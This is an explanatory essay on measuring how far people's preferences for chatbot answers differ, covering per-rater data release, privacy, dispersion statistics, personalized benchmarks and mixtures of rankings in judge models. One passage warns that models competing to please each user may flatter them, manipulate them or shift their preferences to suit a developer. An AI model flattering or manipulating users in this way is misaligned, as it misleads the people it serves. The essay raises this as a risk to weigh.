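Even a reliable result for a group can hide disagreement within it. Suppose 55% of women and 65% of men prefer the blunt answer to the tenant's question. Separate reports for women and men would both show a majority for the blunt answer, although 45% of the women and 35% of the men wanted the careful one. Reporting by demographic group can help find people whom a model serves badly on average, but not people who have only a preference in common.

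### Releasing each rater's judgments

A builder who publishes individual judgments doesn't have to think of every useful grouping in advance, because others can regroup the judgments later, though only as far as the published data allows.

| What the builder releases | What others can find out later |
|---|---|
| One label per item | Which answer the builder recorded as the winner |
| Every rating of each item | How evenly raters split |
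| Every rating, with an anonymous ID for each rater | Whether the same people keep dissenting |
| Every rating, with IDs and facts about the raters | How results differ by age, language or any other recorded trait |

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree without collecting new ratings. With the support of the datasets' creators, they released the separate judgments behind the published labels in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The release restored the pairs that NVIDIA had filtered out of HelpSteer2, which grew from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. The separate judgments in MultiPref also allowed Jha to compare experts with crowdworkers.

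Arena once released more about its voters than it did in the 2025 data. In 2023, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published 33,000 conversations with each user's vote and an anonymous ID (LMSYS, 2023). Such IDs let researchers follow one person across several votes, as Gârbacea and colleagues did to rank models for individual users. Arena also publishes its past leaderboards with a category column, but nobody can regroup their finished scores by voter. Its public ranking software, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, could handle data about voters, since it comes with an example that analyzes voting patterns in PRISM, where researchers had recorded who the participants were.

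The main objection to releasing more is privacy. An anonymous ID links all of a person's prompts, and a few about a job, a town and an illness may be enough to identify them. Adding age, ethnicity and politics makes identification easier, especially for people with a rare combination of traits. European data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, so a builder can't simply collect and publish it.

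A builder can reduce the risk of raters being identified by publishing ratings without the conversations, using broad age brackets, or giving the full data only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Many statistical agencies withhold results for very small groups, which protects their members but leaves out the people whose preferences a pooled score already reflects least. For these groups, restricting access is better than withholding results, because researchers can still check how well the models serve them.

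### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report how those systems perform for specific groups. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 13, the instructions for such a system must state, "when appropriate", how it performs for the specific people or groups "on which the system is intended to be used". Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover the system's accuracy for those people or groups as well as its expected overall accuracy.

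An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act does not require a chatbot leaderboard to publish results by age or ethnicity. The groups it refers to also differ from a leaderboard's voters. For example, the developer of a hiring tool would have to consider how accurately the tool assesses applicants from different groups, whether or not the applicants like or even see its answers.

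## Whether benchmarks should report the spread of preferences

Suppose users score two models out of 10. Everyone gives the steady model a 7. Three-quarters give the divisive model a 9 and the rest give it a 1, so it also averages 7. A leaderboard with only average scores would show a tie. If the same people voted for the model they preferred, the divisive model would win 75–25 and finish about 190 rating points ahead, although a quarter of users find it nearly useless.

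The better model depends on who is choosing. A city council that must give every resident the same chatbot has good reason to pick the steady one, while someone who can try both loses little by starting with the divisive one. Both choosers need to know the preference dispersion, which is how much users' preferences differ, apart from random error in their votes.

### Four ways to measure dispersion

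Suppose five tenants each compare a blunt model with a careful one on many questions. If the group is uniform, every tenant picks the blunt model's answer 60% of the time. If it is divided, they pick it 90%, 80%, 70%, 30% and 30% of the time, which also averages 60%.

| Measure | Uniform group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Average split on a question | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Entropy of that split | 0.97 | 0.97 |
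| Standard deviation of the blunt model's win rate between tenants | 0 points | 25 points |
| Tenants whose favorite is not the top model | 0% | 40% |
| Blunt model's win rate in its worst group | 60% | 30% to 60%, depending on the groups |

Entropy measures how evenly votes are divided. If a share $p$ of people choose one answer, it is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when votes split evenly. It changes little near the middle (a 70–30 split still scores 0.88), so most readers would find the split itself easier to interpret. Neither figure distinguishes the uniform group from the divided one, because neither shows whether the same people keep dissenting.

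The standard deviation between users distinguishes them but doesn't show whether anyone prefers the other model. If one tenant picks the blunt model 65% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time, the standard deviation is 15 points, yet the blunt model suits both better.

The share of users with a different favorite is easier to understand, but it counts a 51% preference the same as a 95% one. It also grows as developers add similar models. If 20 almost equally good models were each the favorite of 5% of users, 95% of users would prefer a model other than the top one, but few of them would lose much by using the top one. The local stability test that Haghtalab and colleagues apply to rankings is less sensitive to this, because it counts only users who agree on the same excluded model.

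The worst-group score depends on how the builder groups people. If the two tenants at 30% form a group, the score is 30%. If one of them is grouped with the tenant at 90% and the other with the tenants at 80% and 70%, both groups average 60% and the score no longer shows the division.

### Correcting for noise

Users with identical tastes will still have different win rates if each casts only a few votes. Suppose every user would pick each of two models half the time, and each casts 25 votes. The standard deviation of their measured win rates will be

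$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. A benchmark that published the raw figure would report a spread where none exists.

Now suppose the observed standard deviation is 0.20. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, whose square root is about 0.17. This slightly overcorrects, because votes are less noisy for users who strongly prefer one model. If $n$ is the number of votes per user, $\mu$ the average win rate and $s$ the observed standard deviation, the exact correction is

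$$\tau^2 = \frac{n s^2 - \mu(1-\mu)}{n-1}$$

Here it gives (25 × 0.04 − 0.25)/24, or about 0.031, so the real standard deviation $\tau$ is about 0.18. If users' true win rates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie between 32% and 68%.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. With 100 users, the 95% interval for the real standard deviation runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.21. With 20 users, it runs from about 0.07 to 0.24.

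Noise affects the other measures too. If each user cast 25 votes and had a 55% chance of picking the top model each time, about 31% of users would still pick its rival more often. A benchmark that counted each user's favorite would report that nearly a third of users preferred the rival.

A builder who only wants to know whether tastes differ needs far fewer votes from each person. Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two models on two prompts. If everyone is equally likely to pick either model, a person's two votes will favor the same model 50% of the time. If the probability of picking a given model instead varies across people with a true standard deviation of 0.18, the two votes will match about 56% of the time. The standard error is 1.6 points, so 2,000 votes are enough to detect the difference, but not to identify any one person's favorite.

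None of this separates differences in what people prefer from differences in what they ask about, so the builder has to either give everyone the same prompts or say that the figure includes both.

The spread of preferences between users also affects the precision of the average. If 100 users cast 25 votes each and the analyst treats all 2,500 votes as independent, the standard error of a 50% win rate is one point. But votes from the same person tend to agree. If the observed standard deviation of users' individual win rates is 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√100, or two points. Ignoring this makes even a leaderboard's headline win rate look more precise than it is.

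### The case for publishing dispersion

The argument starts from the premise that users cannot tell from an average which model suits them. In the divided group, all five tenants would choose the blunt model if they followed the average, but two would be better off ignoring the average.

The usual reply is that models trained on pooled preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have never tried a model suited to them and so cannot know what they are missing. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that they are missing much. Measuring the spread of preferences would help show how much, at least for the differences among existing models.

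Users can't choose a model from the spread of preferences alone. Someone who reads that 40% of people prefer the more careful of two models learns only that both may be worth trying. Benchmarks should also publish examples of the prompts that divided people most, so readers can see which answers they would have chosen.

The second premise is that builders can estimate dispersion. The correction above deals with random error, but it requires several votes from people the builder can recognize, and Arena's recent public data don't identify voters. Preferences may also change. Gârbacea suggests that preferences about communication style and level of expertise are fairly stable, while the desired depth or tolerance for risk varies with the occasion. If someone wants blunt answers on Monday and careful ones on Friday, a month of votes will make that person look indifferent. Measured dispersion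 therefore mostly reflects lasting differences, which are the ones that matter when choosing a model for daily use.

The last premise is that publishing the spread of preferences would change decisions. It plainly should change the city council's decision, but there is little evidence about real choices. Some of the ten people who tried Jung and colleagues' interactive leaderboard reconsidered their choice after seeing results by topic, but the tool did not show them how much users disagreed.

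Buyers and journalists want one headline number, and a benchmark can still give them the average. Combining the average and the spread into a single score would be a mistake. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average, for example, would leave the steady model with 7 points and the divisive one with about 3.5. A model that everyone scored 4 would then beat the divisive one, which three-quarters of users scored 9.

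Flattery is a more serious worry. A tenant who is sure the landlord is a crook may give the highest score to the model whose answer agrees. If developers compete to please each user separately, they may build models that give people the answers they want to hear. Gârbacea warns that models that learn a person's preferences could also become better at manipulating that person, or could gradually shift those preferences to suit the developer.

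Pooled votes don't prevent this, since a flattering model also wins them if most voters enjoy being flattered. Pooling may also cause the opposite problem of too much neutrality. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The risk of flattery is a good reason not to make each user's satisfaction the target, but a much weaker reason not to publish how far users disagree.

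Some disagreements should not count at all, such as a split over an answer with a false date. Gârbacea proposes adapting models freely to preferences about style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, but only with safeguards on sensitive or value-laden topics. The standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to other people would stay the same for everyone.

A benchmark could follow the same division, but many items would fall on both sides. The tenants' disagreement seems to be about tone, but the blunt answer is also false if the lease allows the deduction. The builder would have to check the facts first, then measure the spread of preferences only among the accurate answers. Builders will sometimes misclassify items, so they should publish which ones they excluded and why.

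### Benchmarks for individual users

A benchmark can test whether a model suits particular users instead of reporting how much users differ. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each asked by a different user, from an earlier dataset that also lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

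The best reward model was right on 75.9% of pairs in its strongest subject area. Ma and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with personalization, but this test gave the models only the question and the two answers. Without information about the user, they could only guess.

If the answers differed only in how well they suited one person, such guesses would be right half the time. The models did better partly because what some users wanted would also help most people in their position. One user with a problem at work, for example, wanted help with talking to a supervisor. Human raters also scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Style may have helped the models too, since a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time.

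Adding users' past questions to the input made the reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first used that history to predict what the user wanted. When Gemini 3 Flash received a list of what the user actually wanted, it was right 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out what someone wants. However, this test was easy for Gemini because it had written the answers to fit the lists.

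Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They ranked six reward models by how well each picked the best of 16 answers, and again by how well each trained another model. The benchmark ranking had correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with these two rankings. Two older personalized benchmarks did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, however, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

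*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots against user profiles. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from preferences that people in the PRISM study had stated about qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety. Each question has one answer that fits the profile and one that doesn't. The set has 23,763 items for 1,396 users from 74 countries and regions.

The chatbot under test receives the profile and the question and writes its own answer. Three LLM judges then score that answer alongside the two prepared ones. It passes if at least two judges each score it at least 20 points out of 100 above the unsuitable answer and no more than three points below the suitable one.

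| Model | Answers that fit the user's profile |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 67.5% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.6% |

The prepared answers are sound. In a blind check of more than 6,000 items, people who picked a winner chose the intended answer 97% of the time. The judges' verdicts are less reliable. They matched a human reviewer's on 86.5% of 200 cases, but most verdicts were passes, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Corrected for this, agreement was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three judges, GPT-4o, Doubao and DeepSeek-V3, were also tested, so each helped to grade its own answers.

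Across the five models, scores ranged from 83% to 95% for users born in Portugal, but from 6% to 28% for Brazil and from 0% to 44% for Kenya. The results for Brazil and Kenya may each come from a single person, because the published figures for both countries are all multiples of one-eighteenth and the average user supplied 17 items. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the results as national estimates.

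Both benchmarks reward a model for adapting to a person, which an average preference score does not measure. Neither measures the spread of preferences, because neither has many users judge the same pair of answers. Both also check answers against a description of the user, who might have preferred something else.

### Scoring models on predicting the split

A third approach is to have a model predict how people's votes will divide. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model should predict the fraction of users who prefer each answer. They tested an existing reward model on 150 pairs. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the estimated fractions when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. Three annotators made the estimates by guessing how ten people would vote. Such guesses are an inexpensive way to approximate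 a split, but they record what annotators believe about other people.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use real answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. They measure a prediction's error by the total variation distance, which is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the prediction to come true. The score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{error of the prediction}}{\text{error of guessing an even split}}\right)$$

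Suppose 80% of people choose the blunt answer. A prediction of 70% is off by 10 percentage points and a prediction of 50% is off by 30, so the 70% prediction scores 67. Predicting that everyone will choose the blunt answer scores 33. If only 60% of people choose it, that same prediction scores −300. To avoid such extreme values, Hu and colleagues divide the prediction error by the average error of 50% predictions across each dataset.

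The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than guessing an even split. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76–24 on a two-option question), and the training made predictions worse on the most divisive questions.

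The choice of measure matters here too. Ni and colleagues used one measure of whether a model can identify contested items and another of how far its predicted splits are from the real ones. Only the second detects the error when a model predicts 80–20 and people split 20–80, because the predicted amount of disagreement is right but the direction is wrong. On the most contested HelpSteer2 items, the best result without fine-tuning was an average error of 18 percentage points. Always predicting an even split would have been off by at most 17, because the minority made up at least a third of raters on each item. The models were not told that all these items were contested, but the comparison suggests that they could predict little about how raters split on them.

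The approach also extends to images. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) finds that models predict the spread of people's judgments less well for questions about images than for questions about texts.

A builder can score predictions of how preferences split even when each item has only one vote, as on Arena. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train LLM judges with a reward of $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted share for one answer and $y$ is 1 if the single vote went to that answer and 0 if it didn't. If 60% of people prefer the answer, predicting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, while predicting 1 gives only 0.60. Over many items, predicting the true split gives the highest average reward, even though nobody observes the split on any one item.

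With the same total number of labels, 50,000 pairs with one vote each trained better judges than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The judge built on Gemma 2 9B had an average squared error of 0.076 when trained on single votes and 0.097 when trained on repeated ones. But making an untrained judge less confident by applying one adjustment to all items reduced its error to 0.084. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different people, so the judges learned how Gemini simulates disagreement between people.

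A reward model that always picks one winner cannot represent a split in preferences. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a careful one and the model gives the blunt answer a 100% chance of being preferred, the squared error is 0.16. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead combines several weaker reward models. If three out of five score the blunt answer higher and two score the careful one higher, together they reproduce the 60–40 split. On real data, a small group of such models matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks one winner could.

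A chatbot could predict a 60–40 split in preferences perfectly and still give everyone the blunt answer, including the people who want a different one.

### More than one ranking inside a judge

Averages can hide structure in a language model's choices, as they can in people's. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. The models chose which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope was longer-lived, or which person a runaway car should hit.

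If a model chose by a single ranking with random slips, and it picked A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

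Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own weight. On pairs left out of the fit, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

They applied the same method to people's answers to the car dilemmas. One ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. A second, which protected doctors and executives instead, accounted for 26%, and a third for the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one. If a builder used this model to judge such dilemmas, the other two human rankings would have almost no influence on the results.

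Two models' average rankings can also be similar even if some of the individual rankings conflict, or differ even if some of them agree. A builder who chooses a judge by how closely its average verdicts match people's could therefore not notice that it switches between incompatible standards.

The different rankings found in a judge model do not necessarily represent different human viewpoints. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, because it was confused about a fact. The researchers have not independently checked what the rankings represent, and related errors across items could produce similar patterns. The models judged jokes, people, cities and isotopes, not chatbot answers, so running the same test on preference pairs would be a useful next step.

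### A minimal report

The table below combines these measures and is not an existing standard. Its example figures are invented. In the example, 100 panelists compare models A and B, each voting on the same 25 prompts.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Average win rate, with a margin that allows for repeated votes by the same people | A wins 55%, ±4 points |
| Split on each prompt | 9 of 25 prompts closer than 60–40 |
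| Standard deviation of win rates between users, corrected for noise | 18 points (95% interval 14 to 21) |
| Share of users who prefer the lower-ranked model, corrected for noise | About 39% |
| Lowest result among groups named in advance, with its sample size | 48%, ±9 points, among 20 panelists over 55 |
| Items excluded from the dispersion figures, with reasons | 6 prompts where one answer contained a factual error |

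Covering a full leaderboard this way would take many votes. Each pair of models takes 2,500, so the 190 pairs among the top 20 models would take 475,000. The three pairs among the top three models would take only 7,500, or 75 from each panelist.
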